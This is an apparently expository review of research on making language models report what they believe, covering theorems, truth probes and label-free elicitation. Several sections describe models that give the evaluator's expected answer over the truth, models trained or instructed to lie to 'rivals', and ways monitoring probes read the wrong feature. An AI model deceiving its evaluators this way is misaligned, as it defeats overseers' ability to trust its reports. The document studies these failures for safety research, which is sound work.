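In Friedl and colleagues' code-checking example, the variable Y is whether a program is correct. The AI system examines the program and gives an answer D, and an engineer gives a verdict E. Developers who don't observe Y can't reward the truth directly, so the reward is 1 if D matches E and 0 otherwise. A second diagram represents the AI system's beliefs about the world, and an honest answer is the most probable value of Y in that diagram. Friedl and colleagues call a system *robustly capable* if it earns the highest possible expected reward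 under every distribution of circumstances being considered.

Their Theorem 4.1 shows that if the information available to the system is enough to determine whether the program is correct, then above some level of capability the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones. The proof uses an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, two members of the team, which shows that if a system's expected reward is always within δ of the maximum across a wide range of changes to the environment, the errors in its model of the world are at most proportional to δ. The true model gives the right answer a probability of 1, so the system's model gives it at least 1 − Cδ for some constant C. Once Cδ is below one half, the right answer is the system's best guess.

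The theorem has technical conditions. The best policy must vary with the environment, and the system's answer must affect the reward only directly.

### When the evaluator makes mistakes

Theorem 5.1 covers an evaluator who makes predictable mistakes during training. Suppose the engineer overlooks 90% of race conditions (timing-dependent bugs), and the system recognizes one. Answering "correct" earns an expected reward of 0.9, and answering "incorrect" earns 0.1. Every robustly capable system therefore gives the dishonest answer in such cases. The theorem applies only when the mistakes change the evaluator's most likely verdict. If the engineer overlooked only 40% of these bugs, the honest answer would earn more, 0.6 against 0.4.

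Developers could avoid this by training only on programs that the engineer always judges correctly, but Theorem 5.2 shows that this doesn't guarantee honesty either. On those programs, the same answers are best whether the goal is to give the true answer or to match the engineer's verdict. A system that pursues the second goal therefore gets the maximum reward in training. If it later encounters a program with a bug that it can detect but the engineer can't, it answers "correct", whereas an honest system would answer "incorrect". A training strategy that is *indifferent* between systems that perform equally well in training may produce either the honest system or the one that matches the engineer.

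The theorem depends mainly on this assumption. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two systems if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. If one of the two is dishonest, it follows almost immediately that the strategy may produce a dishonest system. The theorem doesn't give the probability of this outcome, and it would hold even if 99 training runs in 100 produced an honest system.

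According to the paper's abstract, which omits this condition, no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behavior is certain to produce an honest system. But suppose a learning algorithm always finds the simplest policy that fits the feedback, and honest reporting is simpler than imitating the engineer. Training would then produce an honest system using feedback on behavior alone. The theorem doesn't exclude this, because the strategy would not be indifferent if the developers knew both facts. It is unclear how they could establish that honest reporting is simpler.

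Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the system describe the world with the same variables, and that the system is never mistaken about what it observes. These assumptions simplify the definition of honesty, so dropping them would not make the problem easier. For example, if the system had no variable matching the one in the question, it would be unclear what counts as an honest answer.

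The result does not cover strategies that use a model's internals, which Friedl and colleagues leave to future work. For example, developers could penalize a system whose answer depends on its representation of the engineer rather than on its own assessment of the program. This would break the tie between the two systems, but developers would first have to tell the two representations apart. If they used CCS for that, they would face the ambiguity that Farquhar and colleagues proved.

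### Training with descriptions of the evaluator

Another possible way around the impossibility proofs is to vary the evaluator and describe each one to the model. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) attach a description of the evaluator to every training example, then ask the trained model to respond as if to an ideal evaluator. This adds the assumption that the model generalizes from the evaluators it has seen to a better one.

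In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion parameters, to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. When the user was wrong, the model earned 1 for objecting and s for agreeing. The value of s varied between 0.5 and 1.5 during training, and the prompt described it as the evaluator's suggestibility. Harris and colleagues then tested the model with a suggestibility of 0%. They report these averages over nine runs:

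| Training | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No description of the evaluator | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Descriptions shuffled at random | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The averages don't show that the runs with correct descriptions split into two groups. Six learned to respond strongly to the description, and three kept agreeing with users who were wrong.

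The result is compatible with Theorem 5.2, because a model could treat 0% like 150% and still earn the maximum reward in training. The successful runs show that training doesn't always lead to such a policy. But the experiment is easier than the problem the theorem addresses, because the reward was computed from the right answers, and objecting to a wrong answer already earned more reward than agreeing whenever s was below 1. The model therefore only had to report things that at least one training evaluator would have rewarded.

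Their other experiment required more extrapolation. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on politically slanted articles, each labeled with its slant, and then asked it for articles with the label "UNBIASED", which had not appeared in training. An automatic grader rated 64.8% of the results as even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without labels. But the model scored 82.0% before any of this training, so the new label may only have restored part of the model's earlier even-handedness.

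### A pretrained model's prior as the tie-breaker

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a different reply to the counting argument. Logic treats all 1,024 assignments alike, but a pretrained language model doesn't give them equal probability. We can therefore choose the whole set of answers that the model considers most probable. Qiu and colleagues define the *coherence* of answers a₁, …, a_n as

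$$\chi = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\log_2 P(a_k \mid a_1,\ldots,a_{k-1}) = \log_2 P(a_1,\ldots,a_n).$$

The negative of this quantity is the number of bits needed to encode the answers, so the most coherent set is also the easiest to compress. The definition assumes that the order of the questions doesn't matter, which is only approximately true of real language models. One can search for coherent sets by repeatedly picking a question and drawing a new answer to it, given the current answers to all the others. Qiu and colleagues show that a form of debate between two copies of a model works this way. They also relate their objective to internal coherence maximization, a label-free method that has matched training on correct labels in experiments.

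The prior does break the tie, but not necessarily in favor of the truth. Suppose the prior reflects a population in which 40% believe a conspiracy theory. The believers all give the same ten false answers to ten questions. Everyone else answers each question correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. On any single question, the true answer has a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, so it is the more likely one. For whole sets of answers, the order is different:

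| Set of answers | Probability | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| All ten false, as the theory claims | 0.40 | −1.32 |
| All ten true | 0.21 | −2.26 |
| The first false, the other nine true | 0.02 | −5.43 |

Maximizing coherence would select the ten false answers, and adding questions can make this worse. With three questions, the true set would still be more probable, at 0.44 against 0.40, but with four or more, the false set would be more probable. Qiu and colleagues expect new observations to expose false theories by contradicting them. That would happen here if the believers gave scattered answers to the added questions, but not if their theory covered those questions too.

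Qiu and colleagues say that the data behind a pretrained model makes most coherent but false sets of answers improbable. Their condition for success is that the truth must take fewer bits to encode than an average set of answers drawn from the prior. In the example, the truth takes 2.3 bits and an average set takes 3.8, so the condition holds, but the most coherent set is still false. A sufficient condition would be much stronger, requiring the complete set of true answers to be more probable than every rival set. This is plausible when people's errors are scattered, but not when many people share a mistake. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether the prior and the supervised signals behind it determine a unique answer.

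Their proved guarantees also require labels. If someone has checked N randomly chosen answers, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the accuracy on all the questions differs from the accuracy on the checked ones by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{-2\chi + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

For a set of answers that takes 20 bits to encode, 1,000 labels and δ = 0.05, this bound is about 0.15. With no labels, the formula gives no guarantee, but even a few can help. Qiu and colleagues propose choosing the set of answers that maximizes accuracy on the checked questions minus this bound. In the conspiracy example, a single correct label would be enough to reject the false set, because its bound is smaller by 0.22 but its accuracy is lower by 1.

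The paper's main theorem shows that the guaranteed minimum accuracy is highest when the prior is as close as possible to the distribution that generates the data. Qiu and colleagues stress that this is a worst-case result about a lower bound. They conjecture, with only a heuristic argument, that maximizing coherence without labels is equivalent to training with both labels and regularization.

The theorem also defines accuracy as agreement with answers drawn from the distribution that generates the data. If that distribution is the text people write, an accurate answer is one that people would write. Where people share a mistake, the theorem favors a prior that reproduces it. This doesn't separate the model's belief from the approved answer.

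One of the paper's experiments has the same limitation. Qiu and colleagues tested whether coherence agreed with the quality of eight models, as measured by their ratings on LMArena, a website where people vote for the response they prefer. Increasing the size of the scoring model improved agreement more for models that had only been pretrained than for models also trained on human preferences. But the ratings measure what people approve of, so they can't show that coherence tracks the truth.

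Another experiment gives more direct evidence for coherence. Qiu and colleagues asked GPT-5 to write honest solutions to some mathematics problems and deliberately wrong but convincing ones to others. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters then scored them. It gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it read each solution alone, but reading related solutions together raised the probability of the honest ones more. Coherence thus revealed errors that the small model missed when it judged each solution separately. However, the deceptive solutions were separate lies written on request, and they didn't form a consistent alternative account as the conspiracy theory did.

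In a further test, Qiu and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku twelve scientific and four emotional questions and resampled the answers for 2,048 rounds. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, until the model described photosynthesis in spiritual language. The researchers acknowledge choosing a set-up in which this effect was especially clear. The effect concerns style, not accuracy, but it shows that maximizing coherence can make a model settle into a single persona. If that persona held false but consistent opinions, coherence alone would give no reason to reject them.

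## Experiments with truth probes trained without labels

Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can get a perfect score on contrast-consistent search (CCS) with any list of answers, but their proof doesn't establish which answers a trained probe will give. In experiments, the probe usually finds the most *salient* feature that fits the CCS loss, meaning the one that accounts for the largest differences between activations. Using such a probe to read a model's belief therefore requires an identifying assumption that isn't part of the loss, namely that the belief is more salient than every other feature that fits.

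### CCS in its original tests

Burns and colleagues record the model's activation at the last token of each "Yes" and "No" text, and subtract each group's average so that the final word doesn't dominate the comparison. They then train a linear probe ten times from random starting weights and keep the run with the lowest loss. The probe's answer to a question depends on the average of the probability that the "Yes" text is true and one minus the probability that the "No" text is true.

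They tested six models, including T5 and GPT-J, which are now several years old. The ten datasets ranged from movie reviews to common-sense questions, with equal numbers of each answer. For comparison, they also took the model's own "zero-shot" answers, which it gives without seeing any examples, and a *calibrated* version that shifts the threshold so that half the answers fall on each side. These averages leave out one model that had trained on most of the datasets:

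| Method | Accuracy | Typical variation between prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 62.8% | 6.9 points |
| Calibrated zero-shot | 67.2% | 6.1 points |
| CCS | 71.2% | 3.2 points |
| Probe trained with labels | 83.7% | 2.4 points |

CCS beat the calibrated answers by four points, but more than half of this gain came from T5, whose accuracy rose from 58.8% to 71.5%. The other four models gained less than two points on average.

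Burns and colleagues also tried to make the models answer falsely by putting wrongly answered questions before the real one, hoping that the models would imitate the errors. Most models gave much the same answers as before, but UnifiedQA's calibrated accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The unfamiliar format may have caused UnifiedQA's drop, since Burns and colleagues note that correctly answered questions had a similar effect. This weakens the apparent evidence that CCS read a belief the model didn't report. The result also depended on where they took the activations. In the decoder, the part of the network that writes the answer, the accuracy of CCS fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

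The evidence on generalization is mixed. A probe that Burns and colleagues trained only on product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on the other datasets, so it had learned more than a peculiarity of the reviews. But *Still no lie detector for language models*, which tested CCS and a probe trained with labels, reports that both fail to generalize in very basic ways.

### The top principal component does almost as well

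A simpler method takes the same contrast pairs, subtracts the "No" activation from the "Yes" activation for each question, and finds the direction in which these differences vary most, called their top *principal component*. The sign of a question's difference along this direction determines the answer. In Burns and colleagues' tests, this method reached 70.1% accuracy, about 98% of the accuracy of CCS. Farquhar and colleagues cite an estimate of 97% to 98% for the same ratio. Most of CCS's performance therefore comes from the contrast pairs rather than from its loss function.

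Farquhar and colleagues describe this method as ignoring consistency entirely, but a short calculation shows that it doesn't. Let s⁺ and s⁻ be the scores of a pair's two activations along some direction. After the averages have been subtracted, both scores have mean zero, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(s^{+}-s^{-}) = \mathbb{E}[(s^{+})^2] + \mathbb{E}[(s^{-})^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[s^{+}s^{-}].$$

The first two terms are large when scores lie far from zero, which resembles the confidence that CCS rewards. The last term increases the variance when the two scores have opposite signs, which resembles the consistency that CCS also requires. The top principal component thus reflects rough versions of both requirements. Among the features that reverse within pairs, it favors the one with the largest variance, whether or not that feature is related to truth.

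Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and the principal component agreed more often than two independent methods of equal accuracy would. Two independent methods that are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of questions, with both right on 64% and both wrong on 4%. Greater agreement suggests that the two methods find much the same feature. It doesn't show which feature, because two probes that both read the model's belief would also share its mistakes.

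### Adding a random word

Farquhar and colleagues tested the effect of a more salient feature by adding one. They used T5-11B, T5-FLAN-XXL (a version of T5-11B trained further to follow instructions), and Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. They compared CCS with principal component analysis (PCA) and with k-means, which sorts the differences into two clusters. They ran each method from 50 random starting points (seeds).

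In one experiment, every text ended with "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. On movie reviews in Chinchilla, CCS, PCA and k-means all fell to chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. PCA and k-means sorted the reviews by the added word instead. The CCS results split into two groups, and many of the probes identified the added word with 100% accuracy. The runs differed only in the probe's random starting weights. Burns and colleagues keep the run with the lowest loss, but this does not rule out probes for the added word, because their loss can be as low as that of a probe for sentiment.

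The added word can have an effect even though both texts in a pair contain it, because a feature can depend on the word and the answer together. The earlier example was a feature that treats "Yes" and "No" one way on geography questions and the opposite way on all others. Chinchilla's activations must contain a feature of this kind, or the methods could not have sorted the reviews by the added word.

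The results depended on the dataset and the model. On DBpedia, where the task is to identify the topic of a text, Chinchilla's activations varied more with the right answer than with the added word, so PCA and k-means still found the answer. CCS sometimes found the answer and sometimes the added word. The added words had less effect on T5-FLAN-XXL, although CCS again sometimes found the word instead of the answer. In T5-11B, no label-free method did better than chance on DBpedia. A probe trained with labels solved the task, so the activations contained the answer, but it was not salient enough for the label-free methods to find.

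### Stated and implied opinions

A random word at the end of a review is unrealistic, so Farquhar and colleagues next replaced it with a person's opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then presented a randomly chosen verdict on the review as hers. In Chinchilla, all three methods predicted Alice's verdict instead of the review's sentiment, and CCS probes no longer split between the two depending on the random seed. A single mention of her opinion was enough for this effect in Chinchilla and T5-11B. T5-FLAN-XXL needed several repetitions, and even then some CCS probes didn't predict her verdict.

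These probes may not have detected an opinion at all. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a feature could simply record whether the final word, "positive" or "negative", matches the one in Alice's verdict. The prompt is also a problem, because the text to evaluate was "I think it is positive", in a passage which says that everyone copies Alice. If the speaker copies her too, that sentence is true whenever Alice thinks the review is positive, so a probe that tracks Alice's opinion could be detecting the model's belief about what the speaker thinks.

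In a third experiment, the prompt only implied the opinion. It showed Alice identifying topics correctly, except that she refused to say "company" because she opposed capitalism. Half of the test texts were about companies. In Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer on these texts, while CCS remained accurate on the other texts. PCA and k-means were more robust here, mostly giving the right topic on both kinds of text. T5-FLAN-XXL also stayed accurate on both.

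The wording matters here too, because each test text ended with a statement such as "Alice says 'Choice 1'". Alice usually refuses to name the right topic, so the wrong topic is the correct prediction of what she says. The experiment still shows that probes trained the same way can find different features when their random seeds differ, but it doesn't show that the probes that followed Alice misread the model's belief about the completed sentence.

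Finally, Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary variations in prompt wording, without adding a rival feature. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the label-free methods were more accurate in Chinchilla when the prompt included an instruction to interpret questions literally and avoid myths. PCA and k-means improved most. The differences were less systematic in the other two models. Choosing the most accurate prompt requires labels. It is also unclear whether that prompt reveals a belief the model already had, since the instruction may change how the model interprets the question.

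### What planted features can and cannot show

Adding "Banana" to half of the texts changes what the methods find, so the training objective doesn't single out truth. The theorem showed this for idealized probes, and these experiments confirm it in trained networks. They also show that restricting the probe to be linear and testing several seeds doesn't reliably solve the problem.

These experiments can't show how often natural data contain a rival feature as salient as the planted one. Farquhar and colleagues chose the rival feature, balanced it evenly and made it unrelated to the right answer, so any mistake was easy to see. A natural rival would often be harder to notice. For example, if the approved answer matches the truth on 95% of questions, a probe that detects the approved answer is 95% accurate, and most researchers would call that a success.

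There is also evidence that truth can be salient enough for probes to find without labels. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023) describes "quirky" models, which researchers trained to give false outputs in some contexts. Probes trained on the middle layers using only truthful examples, including some trained without labels, could also identify the right answer on untruthful ones. The right answer and the model's output are the same on truthful examples, so the probes could have learned to track either. Their success on untruthful examples suggests that the right answer was more salient than the output in these models.

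The choice of contrast pairs can introduce a property that a probe might detect instead of truth. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, applied CCS to matched harmful and safe statements in 16 models and interpreted the scores as internal beliefs. But the safe statement in a pair is usually both true and the one that people approve of, so a probe that separates them could be detecting truth, approval, or how offensive the statement is. As a control, Sadiekh et al. replaced the word "not" with a meaningless string. This worsened the scores in some models but not in others, where the scores evidently didn't depend on what "not" means.

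### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, replaced the probe with a search for labels that make sense together. Their method, *internal coherence maximization* (ICM), shows a pretrained model a set of labeled examples and measures how well it can predict each label from all the others. For a set D of examples x_i with labels y_i, the score is

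$$U(D) = \alpha\sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all other labeled examples}\big) - I(D).$$

The sum is called *mutual predictability*. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one math problem both labeled "true", and α sets the balance between the two terms. Without the second term, the search could succeed by giving every example the same label.

Checking every possible set of labels would take too long, so ICM builds one up gradually. It starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and fixes any contradictions this creates. It always keeps a change that improves the score, and sometimes keeps one that doesn't, so that it can recover from a poor starting point. With the published settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being kept at the first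 step but only 2% at the thousandth. The model then learns from the finished labels, either as examples in its prompt or through further training.

Wen and colleagues compared the resulting accuracy with CCS and with training on existing labels. They used pretrained Llama models, with 8 billion parameters for the math task and 70 billion for the others:

| Task | ICM | CCS | Training on existing labels |
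|---|---|---|---|
| Is this math solution correct? (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 67.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 63.0% | 92.0% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 53.0% | 65.5% |

The labels for the first two tasks were the correct answers, and the labels for Alpaca came from individual human annotators. On another task, the model had to decide which of two blog posts a man had written. ICM reached about 80% accuracy, the same as training on correct labels, while human judges reached 60%. This is good evidence that ICM doesn't just reproduce the judgments people would make.

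Labels from ICM also worked better than labels with the same number of randomly placed errors. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels, including the wrong ones, fit the model's own understanding of the task more closely. If so, ICM recovers something internal to the model, but this result doesn't show whether that is a belief or an understanding of what people approve of.

A larger test used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored as well as a version trained with human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower ones on math and code. The scores came from a reward model based on Claude 4 Opus that rates the quality of responses, so the test did not measure whether ICM had found the language model's beliefs.

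### Why ICM succeeds on ordinary benchmarks

ICM finds only concepts that are already salient to the model. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. Because this rule is unrelated to the model's concept of a good poem, ICM did no better than chance.

The opposite case, where a false set of labels is the most salient, is more dangerous. Like Qiu and colleagues' coherence score, mutual predictability ranks a character's consistent opinions above the truth if the model can predict those opinions more reliably. ICM therefore still depends on an assumption about salience, though a different one.

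Later experiments suggest that success on these benchmarks requires much less than ICM. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave models a few examples with random labels. This closed 53% to 93% of the gap between zero-shot accuracy and accuracy when prompted with many correct labels. The examples apparently help by showing the model the kind of task it faces. A simple method that reuses the model's predictions as examples for the next round and removes contradictions closed 83% to 100% of the gap. When the correct concept is this easy to elicit, high accuracy is weak evidence that a method would choose it over a strong competing concept.

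The TruthfulQA result has a more specific weakness. Wen and colleagues describe their consistency rule as forbidding two different answers from both being true, but according to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule actually grouped answers by their correct labels. For example, London, Rome and Moscow are all wrong answers to a question about Europe's largest city that is not a national capital, so the method had to give them the same label. If the model recognizes one as wrong, it labels the others correctly too. This leak of correct labels probably doesn't explain the whole result, because Wen and colleagues found that removing the rule lowered accuracy only moderately.

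Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM with the published code. On Alpaca, ICM's label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search finished. Someone with correct labels could stop the search at the peak, but ICM is meant for people who don't have them.

### Three kinds of harder data

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual benchmarks make label-free methods look too good. In these benchmarks, truth is the most salient feature, true and false examples are about equally common, and the model can answer every question. Canavan and colleagues built datasets that each lack one of these properties. Most tests used Llama 3.1 8B. The methods included CCS, PCA and several forms of prompting, as well as "easy-to-hard" probes, which were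 trained with labels on simple comparisons of numbers.

The set-up favored the label-free probes in two ways. Canavan and colleagues used labels to decide which side of each probe meant "true", and they chose the layer where CCS worked best on unmodified math problems.

*Salient features other than truth.* The researchers first added features unrelated to the correct solution to math problems, much as Farquhar and colleagues had done. When the prompt reported that a professor favored one of two solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 points. Extra punctuation changed the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points, and a different grammatical tense changed it by less than 2.

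The next experiments used datasets that contain rival features naturally. LIAR is a collection of political statements, each labeled for factual correctness and for political stance, and the two labels are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method followed stance, as it should. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, every method except ensembles of principal components still agreed more with the stance labels. Part of the reason may be that a model of this size can classify a statement's politics more easily than its accuracy. If so, the model's belief about factual correctness was partly missing as well as less salient.

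Results were similar for Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites. When the question was whether comments were sexually explicit, every method except one form of prompting matched the toxicity labels about as well as, or better than, the explicitness labels. Naming the property in the prompt usually did not change which feature the methods found.

These results go further than those from planted words by showing that rivals occur in text that people actually write. They don't show how common rivals are, because Canavan and colleagues deliberately chose features already known to cause trouble.

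*Unequal numbers of true and false examples.* *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* had already shown that imbalance can make CCS fail. The normalization step explains why. Suppose one coordinate is +1 when a text is true and −1 when it is false, and that a proportion p of the claims are correct. The variance of this coordinate among the "Yes" texts is

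$$4p(1-p).$$

If a truth coordinate is +1 for correct claims and −1 for incorrect ones, its variance is 1 when half of the claims are correct, but only about 0.04 when 99% are. If all of them are correct, subtracting the average removes the coordinate. The choice of data can therefore make a feature less salient even if the model represents it just as strongly.

On math problems, CCS and PCA became much worse when all the training solutions were correct, as the formula predicts. When all of them were incorrect, the two methods did as well as on balanced data or better, although the formula predicts that truth should vanish in that case too. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising. It may happen because the model represents degrees of confidence instead of a simple yes or no, and wrong solutions vary more than right ones in how wrong they look.

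The more realistic test used sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malicious software. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method that used them reached an AUROC above 0.75. An easy-to-hard probe, which doesn't use these examples, reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 on the 8B model. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports that label-free methods did poorly even on balanced data, partly because features such as answer length were more salient than malice.

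*Questions without a definite answer.* The last dataset mixed math solutions with political opinions, such as claims about what the law ought to be. A good method would be confident about the math and undecided about the opinions. Canavan and colleagues measured this by the share of the total variance in scores that came from differences among the math solutions. This share would be 50% if a method treated both kinds of statement alike, and 91% if the opinions had the same average score as the math but a tenth of its variance. Every label-free and easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on the math.

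Some methods learned to distinguish math from politics. One prompting method labeled all the politically liberal answers correct. The CCS loss penalizes a probe for assigning an opinion a probability of 0.5, although that would be the appropriate response.

### Whether combining methods helps

Canavan and colleagues tested two ways to improve on these results. The first was to train a probe jointly on the CCS loss and on labeled easy examples. The unlabeled data should reveal which features matter for the hard task, and the easy labels should exclude the irrelevant ones. The second was to form an *ensemble*, a weighted combination of 128 or 256 random probes or principal components, in the hope that it includes the right feature even if that feature isn't the most salient.

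Choosing the weights of an ensemble requires a further assumption. In one version, each probe gets a positive weight if it agrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the examples, and a negative weight otherwise. This fails if most of the probes share an error, for example because they respond to political stance. Another version gives more weight to probes that do well on the labeled number comparisons. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on these gets about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6.

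Ensembles of principal components avoided the rival political feature on LIAR but not the rival toxicity feature on Civil Comments, and neither approach worked reliably across the three challenges. Normalizing clusters of similar examples separately, which other researchers had proposed as a remedy for distracting features, gave no appreciable improvement when the prompt included the professor's opinion.

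Adding labels for simple number comparisons also means the method is no longer label-free. These labels can rule out features unrelated to which number is larger, such as text length, but they can't separate the model's belief from the approved answer, because the two are the same on these comparisons.

The method that worked best also changed from one dataset to the next. An ensemble of principal components did best on LIAR, a form of prompting on Civil Comments, and an easy-to-hard probe on the computer commands with the larger model. The researchers could tell which method was best because they had the correct labels. Someone using these methods on questions that nobody can answer would not know which one to trust, and Canavan and colleagues warn that the wrong choice could go unnoticed until it caused serious harm.

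## Experiments that separate truth from labels that usually agree with it

To distinguish a probe that detects truth from one that detects the approved answer, researchers have to construct cases in which the true and approved answers differ. Nearly all the experiments that do this use labels at some step. They therefore test whether truth can be separated in a model's activations from properties that usually agree with it. Label-free recovery requires this separability, but the experiments don't test whether a label-free method would find the truth.

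### Telling the truth to an ally and lying to a rival

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game for this purpose. The prompt gives a language model the value of an "access flag", which is 0 or 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and tell a rival the opposite:

| Flag | User | Truth | Prescribed answer |
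|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ally | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | Ally | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Rival | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | Rival | 0 | 1 |

The model replies with a letter, and the prompt assigns new letters to 0 and 1 in every trial, so a probe can't succeed by predicting one particular letter.

Suppose researchers train a probe on ally trials, using the truth as the label. The prescribed answer matches the truth on every one of these trials, so training a probe for the prescribed answer would use the same data and produce the same probe. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between labels *perfect aliasing*. More ally trials would not remove it, and testing the probe on new ally trials would not reveal it.

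On rival trials, the probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer always sum to one. Suppose the probe gives scores of 0.2 and 0.4 to two rival trials with flag 1, and 0.3 and 0.9 to two with flag 0. Of the four possible comparisons between a flag-1 trial and a flag-0 trial, the flag-1 trial scores higher in only one (0.4 against 0.3), so the AUROC for truth is 0.25. For the prescribed answer, the positive and negative trials are swapped, so the other three comparisons count as correct and the AUROC is 0.75.

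An AUROC near 0 for truth is therefore the same finding as an AUROC near 1 for the prescribed answer. If a probe trained on honest answers fails on a model that has learned to lie, this doesn't show that the model has stopped representing the truth.

Jayabahu trained the language model Gemma-2-9B by rewarding honest answers to allies and false answers to rivals, until it lied on every rival trial in the evaluation. At the last layer, linear probes trained on ally trials had an average AUROC for truth of 0.006 on rival trials, across three training runs. Probes trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so a linear probe could still read the truth from them.

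The mixed probes had about 700 labeled examples and the ally-only probes about 350. The extra examples were all rival trials labeled with the truth, and a monitor would rarely have such examples. Jayabahu didn't compare probes with equal numbers of examples, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. But the mixed probe can't simply be a weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the user's role, because no such sum can equal the prescribed answer for allies and its opposite for rivals, as truth does.

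Another problem is that the prompt states the flag's value, so the probe may read a stored copy of the input. Jayabahu therefore tested a version in which the model has to work out the flag. For example, the prompt might give two queue lengths, 74 and 21, and the rule that the flag is 1 if the first queue is shorter. In Gemma-2-9B, mixed probes stayed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, whereas probes could read a stated flag by layer 4. The delay suggests that these probes read something the model had computed. However, the models didn't lie reliably in this version, so the game doesn't yet include a model that infers the truth and consistently lies about it. In one run, Gemma lied on only 55% of rival trials and answered 73% of ally trials correctly.

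Perfect aliasing also doesn't determine which variable a probe will follow. In the Gemma model that always lied to rivals, probes trained only on ally trials identified the truth perfectly at some earlier layers and reversed only at later ones. This fits earlier experiments on "quirky" models, in which middle-layer probes trained on truthful examples could find the right answer on untruthful ones. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the flag was, ally-only probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 even at the last layer. Both outcomes are consistent with the training data, so a researcher with only ally trials can't tell which has occurred.

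Adding rival trials would not be enough for a label-free method to separate truth from the prescribed answer. Changing the flag from 0 to 1 reverses both variables, for allies and rivals alike, so both satisfy a consistency loss such as the one used in contrast-consistent search. In Jayabahu's mixed probes, the truth labels on rival trials distinguished the two.

### Two perfect probes that disagree

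The same ambiguity can look like a change in the model. Jayabahu instructed Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals, using 15 different wordings and leaving its weights unchanged. Jayabahu trained a probe on ally trials under one wording and tested it, unchanged, under the other 14. Jayabahu also trained a new probe on the ally trials of each wording. On rival trials, the unchanged probe's AUROCs for truth ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. The new probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, which on its own would suggest that some wordings reversed the model's representation of truth.

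Under one wording, both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials the new probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986. Both read the same activations, so the difference must come from the probes rather than the model. Perfect accuracy on ally trials therefore doesn't establish what a probe reads.

Freezing a probe isn't always better than training a new one. When Jayabahu applied mixed probes from the game with a stated flag to the game with an inferred flag, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282 in one model, while new probes reached 1.000.

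### The same input under different instructions

An ally trial and the matching rival trial form the kind of pair that the content-style theorem requires, because the truth stays fixed while the prescribed answer changes. Researchers can construct such a pair without knowing the truth. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) use similar pairs in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*. They ask a model whether a proposed answer to a question is correct, and vary only the instructions for replying. The model may have to reply "Yes" or "No", "True" or "False", "A" or "B", or with a whole sentence. The model's judgment corresponds to content, and the way it must express that judgment corresponds to style.

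For each input, they subtract the activation under one instruction from the activation under another. Without using labels, they then find the directions in which these differences vary most, as in principal component analysis. These directions, typically about eight, span what they call the *expression subspace*.

The next step does. Jang and colleagues train a linear probe, which they call a readout, on answers that a benchmark marks as correct or incorrect, using the ordinary Yes/No question. If w is its direction and the columns of E are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the expression subspace, the corrected readout is

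$$w_{\text{isolated}} = (I - EE^{\top})\,w,$$

which is w without the part that lies in the subspace.

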